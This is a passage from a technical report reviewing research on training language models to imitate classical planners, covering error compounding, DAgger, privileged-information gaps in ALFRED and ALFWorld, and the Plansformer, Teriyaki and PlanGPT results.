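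*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level failure, but left-to-right models can learn the task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026), they learned it on the smaller graphs when given up to 50 million fresh examples. The number of examples they needed rose steeply with graph size. They also needed many more when the loss covered only the path and not the graph description, which is a reason to include the problem text in the loss when fine-tuning on plans. A diffusion model, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order, needed far fewer examples and worked backward from the goal.

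The three-block problem has a mild version of the same trap. A model might learn to put any block it holds in its goal position. When the model is given the correct preceding steps, this rule produces the right steps 4 and 6, `(stack C B)` and `(stack A C)`, but at step 2 it puts A on C instead of on the table. To avoid this mistake, the model only has to check whether C is already in its final place, whereas the check needed in the path-finding task is as long as the path.

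There are two other reasons the result may not carry over directly to classical planning. A wrong first step on the graph makes the goal unreachable because the edges lead only outward, while in Blocksworld it can be undone with extra moves. Working backward is also unusually easy on these graphs, because only one path leads back from the goal. A PDDL goal usually fixes only some of the facts, so many states satisfy it and many actions could have come last. Writing plans in reverse might therefore help much less.

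### Errors that add up

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets a 100-step plan entirely right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, use this calculation to explain why language models cannot guarantee sound long plans.

A more pessimistic result comes from research on *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a learner with error rate ε on the states its expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound. The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path is at most Tε, and in the worst case all T steps could then go wrong.

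Errors can compound in the way the bound allows. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if errors were independent. It fits a learner that has to keep repeating its last output. After one slip, the learner repeats the wrong symbol until another slip happens to correct it.

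Ross and colleagues trace the trouble to the training data, which contain only states that the expert reaches. Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record every state it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

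Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a near-optimal planner. The program received only features of the game image, while the planner had access to the game's full internal state. The same complication arises with ALFRED. Ordinary imitation stopped improving with more demonstrations because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The data therefore had no examples of Mario standing against one, and the learner got stuck there. With DAgger, which adds the expert's actions in states the learner reaches, Mario covered an average of about 3,000 units per stage, and the stages averaged a little over 4,200 units.

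DAgger's guarantee depends on how much damage one wrong action can do. If a wrong action adds at most u steps once the expert takes over again, the bound on the total added steps is about uTε, where ε is now the error rate on states that the learner itself reaches. In Blocksworld, u is 2, because the expert can undo any executable action with one more. In a domain with dead ends, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

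A classical planner suits this method because it can start from any state and answer thousands of queries. Pisano and Navigli already query Fast Downward in this way to grade single actions. But each query starts a new search, so a satisficing planner may give inconsistent answers. Its plan from one state may lead to a second state, and its new plan from there may lead straight back. An optimal planner can't do this if every action has a positive cost, since each recommended action lowers the remaining cost of reaching the goal. An action whose preconditions aren't met is another difficulty, because it produces no new state for the planner to label.

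More recent theory shows that errors don't have to build up. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that, with the usual fine-tuning loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the task if two conditions hold. Some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the expert exactly, and the reward for the whole task must have a fixed maximum, as it does when a plan is scored only as valid or invalid. The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, querying the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on this.

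In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when a network can't reproduce the expert it is trained to imitate. Next-token training may then produce a model much worse than the best one the network could represent, by a factor that grows with sequence length H. They prove that this factor is at least of order H in the worst case for every objective made up of separate losses for each token, including those in DAgger-style methods. Other methods can avoid this growth in principle. But for a simple class of linear models, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can achieve even a factor that grows more slowly than every power of H.

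When a planner chooses actions by searching, the plan does not show that search, and a language model with a fixed number of layers may be unable to reproduce the search. The model's errors can then accumulate over a long plan. If the planner's choices follow a simple rule, the model can learn the rule, and long plans need not be a problem.

The 37% figure is only a rough guide, mainly because errors are not independent. Suppose a model is perfect on nine problems out of ten and 90% accurate per step on the tenth. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but about 90% of its 100-step plans are entirely right. The formula also estimates only exact matches with the reference plan, but a plan can differ from the reference and still be valid. The formula can still be tested, since it implies that a model that gets 98% of its 16-step plans right should get about 96% of its 32-step plans right (0.98²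 ≈ 0.96). A much steeper fall would need another explanation, such as larger problems requiring more look-ahead or containing states unlike any in training.

### Ninety valid plans and one target

If three independent jobs each have two steps that must come in order, such as loading a parcel and then delivering it, the steps can be interleaved in 6!/(2!·2!·2!) = 90 ways. With five jobs, there are 113,400 ways. All of these plans are valid and equally long, so asking for an optimal plan doesn't narrow the choice. The planner returns one of them, and which one may depend on a trivial detail such as the order of the objects in the file.

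When a problem has 90 valid plans and the planner supplies one as the reference, token-level training treats the other 89 as errors. If the planner's choice looks random to the model, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 90, which gives an average loss of ln 90, or about 4.5, per plan. Such a model would write a valid plan every time but match the reference only about once in 90 tries, so a paper that reports only exact matches would greatly understate how well it plans.

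Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, derive what fine-tuning converges to in a simplified setting. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, and assume that the model's prediction depends only on the current node and the target. At the optimum, the probability of moving to node k is

N(target, current, k) / Σⱼ N(target, current, j),

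where N counts how often that move occurs in the training data. If a pair of target and current node never occurs, the output can be anything. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning memorises which nodes occur together and does not combine known routes into new ones.

That conclusion depends heavily on the setting. In this version of Blocksworld, each arrangement of blocks is a single symbol, so the model's input doesn't show when two arrangements differ by one block. A language model that reads the facts one by one has much more to generalise from. The formula is more useful for multiplicity, where it shows that several continuations in the data do no harm in themselves. The model learns the mixture of 90 interleavings, and any sequence it draws from that mixture is valid.

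A model may waste training on the planner's habits, such as handling parcels in the order in which the file lists them. The planner's choice among valid plans isn't random, so a model can lower its loss by learning these habits. This improves exact matches without improving the plans, and it could make the model worse when someone reorders or renames the objects. If models miss the planner's plan partly because a problem has many valid plans, they should produce valid plans much more often than exact matches, and several reference plans per problem should help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in their reward, which gives an invalid plan partial credit for resembling a single reference plan. They suggest comparing it with several instead.

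In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Yoav Goldberg makes the same point about ordinary language: imitation training penalizes a model for giving an equally good answer in other words. He doesn't think this is a convincing reason to abandon imitation, because supervised training works well in practice. A reward based on a validator would accept all 90 plans, but it doesn't guarantee variety either. Wang and colleagues prove that under a common form of reinforcement learning, the model's outputs keep getting less diverse, even after it has solved every training problem.

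### Answers without grounds

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitation can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder reports that one of his examples was a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. Fine-tuning on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches a model to recall the title if it learned it in pre-training, but otherwise teaches it to name a film without that knowledge. Whoever writes the training data usually can't tell which case applies. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, because the larger model has learned more.

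A classical planner used as a teacher finds its answers by search, whereas a larger language model recalls them. A model that can't carry out that search is still trained to output actions such as `(put-down A)` without expressing uncertainty. Training sets also usually leave out problems the planner couldn't solve, so the model isn't trained to write that it has no plan.

The analogy is imperfect because a plan follows from the PDDL, while nobody can derive a film title from the question. Fine-tuning could teach the model the missing procedure, and its answers would then have a basis in the PDDL. Goldberg, who restates Schulman's argument, limits it to questions about the model's stored knowledge and considers supervised training effective for tasks grounded in a given text. Planning falls somewhere between these, as the text determines which plans are valid but doesn't contain one. A commenter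 on Goldberg's post raised the similar case of arithmetic and suggested that algorithmic tasks might be a separate category.

Another commenter objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than before it or after reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that only the largest model hallucinated less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning.

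Later experiments tested the argument more directly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned these answers much more slowly than ones consistent with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that overconfident wrong answers appear at the same time as knowledge, and that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damages its knowledge of earlier ones.

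These results fit Schulman's prediction, but they don't establish his explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts with similar internal representations, and greater overlap causes more forgetting. Interference could make a model hallucinate even if it hasn't learned a general habit of guessing. However, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the manner of the unfamiliar examples in their training data, which looks like a learned habit.

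These experiments all used facts rather than plans, so Schulman's argument remains a hypothesis for planning, though an easy one to test. A model that has learned to assert plans without grounds should write a fluent plan for an unsolvable problem, and the probability it assigns to a plan should be a poor guide to whether the plan is valid. Huang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence against the second prediction. They added deliberate mistakes to the training plans, each followed by a special marker and the correct action. Their best model flagged 99.2% of wrong steps, and 90.5% of its flags were correct, but this training did not make its finished plans valid more often.

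## ALFRED: demonstrations from a planner that sees more than the agent

The four explanations in the previous section all assume that the language model receives the same problem as the planner, which is rarely true in a household. A classical planner needs a complete list of where everything is, but a robot sent to fetch a mug has only a camera and an instruction in English. ALFRED ("Action Learning From Realistic Environments and Directives") is a set of household demonstrations that a planner made using such a list, for training agents that don't have one.

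### From a simulated room to an English instruction

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) contains 8,055 demonstrations of seven kinds of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining an object under a lamp. They take place in AI2-THOR, a simulator with 120 kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms, and average 50 steps each. The agent sees only through its own camera and chooses one of 13 actions at each step. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image.

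To make a demonstration, a program picks a task type, a room, an object and a destination, favouring combinations that are still rare in the dataset. It places the agent and the objects at random but in plausible positions, so a fork may start in a drawer but an apple may not. It then writes the state of the room and the rules of the simulator in PDDL and adds a goal, such as a heated potato resting on a counter top. A planner solves the problem. Shridhar and colleagues don't name the planner in the text, but they cite Hoffmann and Nebel's article on FF for it.

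The program then runs the plan in the simulator. It abandons the attempt if FF finds no plan, or if the agent walks into a wall or opens a door onto itself. Running the plan catches errors that VAL would miss, because the simulator includes physical details that the PDDL leaves out.

Shridhar and colleagues added the English descriptions last. They split a video of each demonstration into segments, using the subgoals in the PDDL plan, and showed it to at least three paid workers. Each worker wrote an overall goal and one instruction per segment, as if directing a "smart robot". Other workers compared the descriptions and rejected those that disagreed with the rest. This produced 25,743 directives, each made up of a goal and its instructions.

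In one example, the goal is to put a watch on the coffee table, and the instructions include going to the TV stand to get it. The workers could write this because they had seen the agent go straight to the TV stand. The instructions so contain some of the planner's information, and an agent that reads only the goal has to find the watch by itself.

The best network in the 2019 paper completed 4.0% of the test tasks in familiar rooms and 0.4% in new ones. People using the same actions and directives completed 91% in new rooms. The network's scores are now out of date, since the network was small and learned English from scratch. They are also weak evidence about the effect of hidden information, because the network had the instructions and still failed. Even in familiar rooms, it scored only 51% on walking to the right place and 32% on picking things up.

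### Four closed cupboards

Suppose a mug is equally likely to be in any of four closed cupboards that look alike. The PDDL problem lists the mug's location, so the planner always opens the right door. The learner sees four identical doors, and each is the one opened in a quarter of the demonstrations. It minimizes its loss by giving each door a probability of 1/4, so it picks the right one 25% of the time. No demonstration opens an empty cupboard, so the learner never learns to keep searching after finding one. A person would open the doors one by one until they found the mug, which would take 2.5 doors on average.

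A larger network or more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call information that only the teacher has *privileged*, and the resulting difference between teacher and learner the *imitation gap*. They prove that a perfectly trained imitator follows the rule

π_IL(o) = E[π_teach(S) | f(S) = o],

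where S is the true state and f(S) is the part of it that the learner observes. For each observation o, the imitator averages the teacher's actions over all the states that look like o. If a language model receives the full PDDL problem, no two states look alike and the gap disappears.

DAgger, which trains the learner on the expert's actions in states the learner reaches, would solve the cupboard problem. When the learner opens an empty cupboard, the planner directs it to the right one, which must be among the other three. A learner that averages over the planner's choices but remembers which doors it has opened would therefore learn to search properly, trying a new door each time.

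This works because every wrong guess rules out a possibility. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor in which the goal is at one of the two ends and the learner can see only a short distance. The expert walks straight to the goal, so a learner that imitates it steps left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If the corridor has ten squares on each side and the learner can see one square ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, while walking steadily in either direction would take 9.

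Averaging is worse still when the learner needs to do something the expert never does. Another of the paper's examples has four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the agent can learn only by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and the others give −2, and their positions change each time. An expert that knows the positions always opens the door with the reward of 2. The imitator picks among those three at random and averages −0.67, although it could have earned 1 by learning the code. DAgger doesn't help because the expert never enters the code, wherever the learner starts.

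### Imitating only where it works

Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, uses imitation only where the learner can reproduce the teacher's choice, and reinforcement learning elsewhere. They give the network an additional output, trained purely by imitation, and measure the distance d between its prediction and the teacher's action. The loss in each state is

w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement learning loss), with w = e^(−αd).

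At the four cupboards, the teacher gives one door a probability of 1 and the additional output gives it 1/4, so d = ln 4. With α = 2, w is 1/16, and the learner is trained almost entirely on reward. Once the mug is in view, the teacher and the additional output agree, w is close to 1, and the learner copies the teacher.

ADVISOR was tested on thirteen tasks, two of which show the effect of hidden information in simulated homes. The robot is given the coordinates of its destination in one task and only the type of object to find in the other.

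| Training method | Success with coordinates | Success with object name only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Fixed mixture of both | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 88.2% | 29.9% |

Imitation nearly matched reinforcement learning when the robot had the coordinates, but did less than half as well when the robot had to search. The two tasks use different simulators, so hidden information may not explain the whole difference. ADVISOR ended up no better than plain reinforcement learning at finding objects, but it learned faster. After a tenth of the training, it succeeded 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% for plain reinforcement learning.

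In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study experts whose extra information lets them get more reward than any learner without it could. They give conditions under which a learner can still find its own best strategy from the expert's advice alone. For other cases, they propose ELF Distillation, which also uses reward from the environment. It outperformed strong baselines in two sets of simple game worlds. Like ADVISOR, it needs an environment to practise in, which a fixed file of plans doesn't provide.

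The opposite approach is to take information away from the expert. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hide part of the task from a human demonstrator, who then has to explore. A classical planner can't explore like this, but a trainer could give it a guess about where the mug is, carry out the plan, and call the planner again with a new guess if the mug isn't there. The record would include the search that ALFRED's demonstrations leave out.

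### ALFWorld and its scripted teacher

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned six of ALFRED's seven task types into text games. The agent types commands such as "open drawer 1" and reads a description of the result. The game lists the furniture at the start but shows what is in a drawer only when the agent opens it. ALFWorld also drops ALFRED's step-by-step instructions, so the agent has to search for what it needs.

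ALFWorld's demonstrations come from a hand-written script that divides each task into subgoals, such as finding the object, picking it up, and finding the microwave. ALFWorld also contains Fast Downward, but the game engine uses it to track the game's state. Training on the demonstrations therefore doesn't test whether a model can imitate a classical planner.

The ALFWorld team first tried reinforcement learning, but their network almost never produced a valid command by chance. They then trained it with DAgger, and it won 22% of the games in unfamiliar rooms. The same network trained on fixed demonstrations from the same script won 9%. Letting the DAgger-trained network try other commands after a failed one raised its score to 37%. DAgger's advantage would be expected from the cupboard example, but it could also come from learning to recover from ordinary mistakes.

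### GPT-2 and the missing soap

Chalvatzaki, Younes and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs*, returned to ALFRED's own plans. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to turn a goal written in English into the high-level part of the plan, without the individual turns and steps. For "Put the soap into the drawer", it wrote:

```
0.GotoLocation(countertop)
1.PickupObject(soap)
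2.GotoLocation(drawer)
3.PutObject(soap,drawer)
```

The goal doesn't indicate that the soap is on the countertop, so GPT-2 wrote the most likely place according to its training data. The learner in the cupboard example would do the same if the mug were in one cupboard more often than in the others. On the simplest type of task, 77% to 82% of GPT-2's plans had every action name right, but only 38% to 41% had every object and place right.

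As an upper bound, Chalvatzaki and colleagues ran Fast Downward on the PDDL files, which list where everything is. GPT-2 did not match it on any type of task. Giving GPT-2 a list of the objects in the room or a description of where the target was relative to other things helped, but neither closed the gap. The description contained the necessary information in a form that was hard to use. For the soap, it listed five pieces of furniture with a rough distance and direction for each, and the model had to work out that it should go to the nearest one, the countertop.

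GPT-2 had the most trouble getting the first location in the plan right. When Chalvatzaki and colleagues added an ALFRED worker's description of the first step, such as walking across the room towards the shelves on the wall, GPT-2 came close to Fast Downward on every type of task. It had already learned how the tasks were structured and mostly lacked information about where to start. That gap was a bigger obstacle for GPT-2 than the search behind the plan, which is short in most ALFRED tasks.

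In the simulator, GPT-2 completed 78% of pick-ups in familiar rooms, against 47% for Fast Downward, which was used as its upper bound. This doesn't mean that GPT-2's plans were better. The program that carried out the plans often failed because the robot was facing the wrong way. If a room had several matching objects, GPT-2 was also allowed to try each in turn, with the simulator reset in between, while Fast Downward was not.

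### How much should the teacher reveal?

Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better than Your Teacher*, measured the cost of hidden information directly. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to play ALFWorld, and it won 65.7% of the games in unfamiliar rooms. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then corrected its failed attempts. GPT-4o could see where the objects were, and five versions of its prompt told it to make more or less use of this. After one round of training on the corrections, the success rates were:

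| Use of hidden information in the corrections | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.1% |
| Moderate | 91.0% |
| Full | 5.2% |

When GPT-4o made full use of the information hidden from the student, its corrections sent the student straight to the right place, as ALFRED's planner does, and the student ended up performing far worse than before. When it made moderate use of that information, it recommended actions that the student could have justified. For example, when it could see a phone on a desk, it advised checking the desks before the drawers because phones are often left on desks. Over many games, the student learned where things usually are in ALFWorld.

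Further rounds brought the score to 91.8%, compared with 37% for the ALFWorld team's network in 2020. Llama3-8B reached the same 91.8% when it acted as its own teacher with access to the hidden information, so the information mattered more than the strength of the teacher. A classical planner could supply the same kind of information, including the best next action, but something else would have to turn "go to stove burner 4" into advice that makes sense to an agent that can't see the kettle.

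The 5.2% may overstate the harm from training on a planner's plans. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each action, and in the full version some of these reasons stated facts the student had no means of knowing, such as that stove burner 4 contained the kettle. The student was therefore trained to assert such facts, which is what Schulman warned about. A planner's plan gives no reasons, so a model that imitates it learns only the actions, such as going to the burner.

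## Plansformer and PlanGPT: fine-tuning on problems paired with plans

When the prompt contains the whole problem, the model has the same information as the planner, but it must still learn to write the plans. In an early attempt, described in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 800 Blocksworld problems paired with plans and used another 200 to monitor training. The model then solved only 82 of 500 new problems (16.4%). These problems were easy, with at most five blocks and mostly eight actions or fewer. Of 50 people who each tried one, 39 succeeded, and Fast Downward found optimal plans in 0.149 seconds on average.

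Fine-tuning did improve on the 1% that GPT-3 had solved with a single worked example in the prompt. In a later version of the paper, Valmeekam and colleagues reported 122 correct plans out of 600, about 20%, and concluded that fine-tuning has a limited effect on planning in Blocksworld. They suggested that language models pick up statistical features of reasoning problems but miss the causal structure. Other groups soon got much higher scores with the same basic method.

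### Plansformer

Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2022) built *Plansformer* by fine-tuning CodeT5, a small language model pre-trained on code in eight programming languages. They generated 18,000 problems in each of four domains and solved them with Fast Downward, using A* search with the LM-cut heuristic, so every reference plan was optimal. They trained a separate model for each domain on 14,400 problems, tested it on the other 3,600, and averaged the results over five random splits.

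The input puts the problem and the rules of the domain into one text. For the three-block problem, it would look roughly like this, with ordinary words in place of the special markers:

```
goal     on A C, on C B, ontable B, clear A
start    on A B, ontable B, ontable C,
         clear A, clear C, handempty
action   pick-up
  needs    clear x, ontable x, handempty
  effects  not ontable x, not clear x,
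           not handempty, holding x
(put-down, stack and unstack follow in the same way)
```

Pallagani and colleagues present Plansformer's input format as less work to write than PDDL because it leaves out the lists of objects and predicates. However, someone still has to define the actions, which is the hard part of writing a domain.

Every training example from a domain contains the same rules, so a model can learn to write plans without using them. Plansformer seems to have done this, since a version trained on one domain could not write valid plans for the other three, even though the input described their actions in full.

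Within its own domain, each model did well:

| Domain | Size of problems | Valid plans | Optimal plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–5 blocks | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2–5 discs | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Grippers | 2–5 balls, 3–5 robots | 83.0% | 69.5% |
| Driverlog | 2–4 packages, 1–3 trucks | 76.6% | 52.6% |

Both columns give shares of all test problems. In Blocksworld, almost every valid plan was also optimal. In Driverlog, where drivers move packages by truck, nearly a third of the valid plans were longer than necessary, so the model was not just copying optimal plans from memory.

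Resemblance to the reference plan was a poor guide to validity. Codex, an OpenAI code model without this training, scored 0.60 on an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1, but only 0.15% of its plans were valid. A Plansformer scored 0.93 on the same measure.

A Plansformer model took less than a tenth of a second per plan, while Fast Downward averaged 10.28 seconds. Pallagani and colleagues call this a 200-fold speed-up, but they compare a model that offers no guarantees about its plans with a search that has to rule out every shorter plan. A satisficing planner such as FF would have been a fairer comparison.

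The paper's headline result, valid plans for 97.05% of Tower of Hanoi test problems, came from a model trained first on Blocksworld and then on 14,400 Hanoi problems. A model trained on Hanoi alone reached 84.97%. Pallagani and colleagues attribute the difference to transfer between similar domains, but the first model had also had twice as much training, and they did not run a control trained only on Hanoi for equally long.

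With two to five blocks, there are only about 2,400 Blocksworld problems that differ in more than the names of the blocks, if each goal specifies the whole arrangement. The training set contained 14,400 problems, so nearly every test problem would have matched a training problem in everything but the names. The model still had to put the right names in the right places, but it rarely needed a plan with an unfamiliar structure.

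Pallagani and colleagues also tested the Blocksworld model on problems from the GPT-3 study, which use different block names. It wrote valid plans for 66% of them, down from 90%. The names may not explain the whole drop, because many goals in that study specify only part of the final arrangement.

### Teriyaki and the first action

*A Framework for Neurosymbolic Robot Action Planning using Large Language Models* (Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni, 2023) replaces the planner with a language model to shorten the wait when a robot has to plan again. The robot handles a jointed object together with a person, who may move a joint at any time and force the robot to replan. The robot can start on the first action while the language model is still writing the rest of the plan. Attolino and colleagues later applied this idea to a local model.

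Teriyaki is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 8,000 plans from the satisficing planner Probe. The prompt contains the start state and the goal but no action rules, so the model has to infer the rules from the plans. The domain involves a jointed object and is awkward because turning one link also changes the angles of all the links after it. Teriyaki wrote valid plans for 95.5% of 1,000 test problems, while Probe solved 98.6%.

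Probe took an average of 2.1 seconds to produce a complete plan, compared with 9.0 for Teriyaki. But Teriyaki cut the wait before the first action by 61%, to about 0.8 seconds. Before each action, a monitoring program uses VAL to check that the preconditions hold in the current state. This stops the robot from attempting an impossible action, but it doesn't check the rest of the plan.

Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni also asked the model for one action at a time, giving it the new state after each. The model then looped, centring the object on one joint and then another. It apparently needed its earlier actions in the prompt to stay with one plan.

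### PlanGPT

In *Learning General Policies for Planning through GPT Models* (2024), Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues trained PlanGPT from random weights instead of starting with a pre-trained model. PlanGPT uses the GPT-2 architecture, but everything it learns comes from planning problems. They trained one model for each of eight domains.

The plans came from LPG, a satisficing planner that begins with an incomplete or faulty plan and repairs it by local search. For each domain, Rossetti and colleagues generated 70,000 problems, used 63,000 for training, and had LPG produce up to four plans per problem. Using multiple plans per problem adds training examples and makes the model less dependent on any one reference plan.

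The encoding uses a single token for each predicate, action and object name, so `(on A B)` becomes three tokens. The input lists the start state and then the goal but, as in Teriyaki, leaves out the action rules. The model continues with the plan, and the loss covers only the plan.

Rossetti and colleagues also removed regularities that the problem generators had introduced by accident. The generator for Logistics, a domain with trucks inside cities and planes between them, always put Truck1 in City1 and Truck2 in City2. The Zenotravel generator started every plane with an empty tank, so a model could learn to refuel without checking the fuel level. The researchers randomised the names and the fuel levels.

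To decide when to stop training, they had the model solve 1,000 held-out problems after each pass through the data, checked the plans with VAL, and kept the version that produced the most valid plans. The usual rule is to stop when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise. In the three domains they examined closely, they trained past that point, and the share of valid plans kept going up even as the loss got worse. In Satellite, the extra training raised the score from 68.0% to 75.3% when the model wrote one plan per problem.

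| Domain | One plan per problem | Ten sampled plans |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Depots | 78.7% | 94.5% |
| Driverlog | 68.4% | 96.5% |
| Floortile | 94.4% | 99.6% |
| Logistics | 66.1% | 77.3% |
| Satellite | 75.3% | 90.1% |
| Visitall | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Zenotravel | 82.7% | 94.7% |

The second column probably counts a problem as solved if any of the ten plans is valid, since random sampling is unlikely to improve the quality of individual plans by 28 points, the gain in Driverlog. If one valid plan is enough, the higher scores depend on a validator to find it.

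Most invalid plans contained an action whose preconditions did not hold. In Logistics, PlanGPT tried to load packages into vehicles that were somewhere else, which looks like losing track of the state. In Satellite, it switched on and calibrated an instrument that could not take the image needed later, which looks like a failure to plan ahead.

When Rossetti and colleagues supplied the first 10%, 20%, 40% or 60% of a valid Logistics plan, PlanGPT's success rate rose from 77.3% to 79.9%, 83.1%, 86.1% and 90%. These rates are very close to the 79%, 81%, 86% and 90% expected if errors were independent and spread evenly along the plan, although the use of ten samples makes the comparison less clean. The results hint that errors arise throughout the plan, since a short opening should have helped much more if the first few choices caused most of the failures.

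In all of these experiments, the main test problems came from the same generators as the training problems. Rossetti and colleagues also tested PlanGPT on problems from past planning competitions. It solved 53.3% in Logistics, 60% in Satellite and at least 86% in each of the other six domains. But they had chosen the sizes of their training problems to match the competition problems, so this did not test PlanGPT on larger problems or new domains, which the next section covers.

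### Why GPT-3 did so much worse

The amount of data was a large part of the reason. Teriyaki also used GPT-3, though a newer version. In its first domain, it wrote valid plans for less than a third of the validation problems after 1,000 examples, and for 95% after 8,000. After 500 examples, it already predicted the next token very accurately, but many of its plans failed because they didn't account for the indirect effects of earlier actions. Valmeekam and colleagues used 1,000 examples, too few to conclude much about fine-tuning in general.

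A Plansformer hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3 solved 66% of problems from the same study, so the problems were not too hard for a language model. Teriyaki suggests that GPT-3 would have done far better if fine-tuned on 14,400 Blocksworld examples, though this is an extrapolation.

The base model also matters, though it is less clear why. In *Understanding the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, Pallagani, Muppasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, a model the same size as CodeT5 but trained on ordinary text without code. At every level of difficulty, fewer than 2% of its plans were valid. The Plansformer paper attributes CodeT5's advantage to the similarity between PDDL and programming languages, but PlanGPT did well without any training on code or English. T5's score was so close to zero that there may have been a problem with its tokenizer or training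 settings.

The evidence about encoding is weaker still. Rossetti and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 on their own data and tested it on the competition problems, where it solved 30% in Logistics and 5% in Driverlog, against 53.3% and 95% for PlanGPT. The two models used different encodings, but they also differed in network, pre-training and maximum text length. CodeT5 was limited to 512 tokens and PlanGPT to 2,048, which could matter a great deal on large problems. It is also only a guess that GPT-3 would have done better with compact notation than with English sentences such as "the red block is clear".

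Valmeekam and colleagues' explanation, that GPT-3 learned statistical features instead of causes, is hard to judge from success rates because it could also be true of the successful models. A 2026 study covered later in the report examines the internals of such models to find out whether it is.

### Bringing the planner back

Rossetti (2025) acknowledges in *Learning general policies for planning through GPT models* that PlanGPT has no formal guarantee that its plans are valid. In *Enhancing GPT-Based Planning Policies by Model-Based Plan Validation*, Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues (2024) added a validator that discards a partial plan during generation as soon as it contains an invalid action, and they report better planning performance. The validator catches invalid actions, PlanGPT's most common error, but it can't find a way out of a dead end because it does not search.

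In 2025, Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues passed PlanGPT's faulty plans back to LPG for repair in *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies*. A validator cuts each plan off at its first invalid action and removes any loops, and LPG then completes the remaining plan. In the four domains where PlanGPT had failed on at least 100 problems, this method repaired 99.8% to 100% of the failures.

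LPG alone solved at least 99.5% of the same problems in each domain when it started from an empty plan, so the main gain from PlanGPT's partial plans was speed. With them, LPG took 85 seconds instead of 129 to reach its best plan in Depots, and 101 instead of 170 in Driverlog, but slightly longer in Satellite. LPG did less well when given the whole faulty plan. In Driverlog it repaired only 87.4% of these plans, because long plans with loops and several errors are hard to fix.

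*A complementary study on PlanGPT* (Abdelkader, Fiorino and Pellier, 2026) compared PlanGPT with two configurations of Fast Downward, greedy search with FF's heuristic and A*, on competition problems. PlanGPT generated one plan per problem, without sampling.

| Domain | PlanGPT | Greedy search | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Depots | 85% | 80% | 30% |
| Driverlog | 80% | 100% | 30% |
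| Logistics | 43% | 100% | 71% |
| Satellite | 60% | 100% | 41% |
| Zenotravel | 90% | 100% | 61% |
| Floortile | 97% | 34% | 7% |
| Average | 79% | 88% | 46% |

Abdelkader and colleagues conclude that PlanGPT is no better than greedy search, which was also usually faster. This is fair on average, but the results vary a lot by domain. In Blocksworld, PlanGPT's plans were never longer than the greedy ones and were sometimes as short as A*'s. Excluding Floortile, however, would lower PlanGPT's average to 76% and raise greedy search's to 97%.

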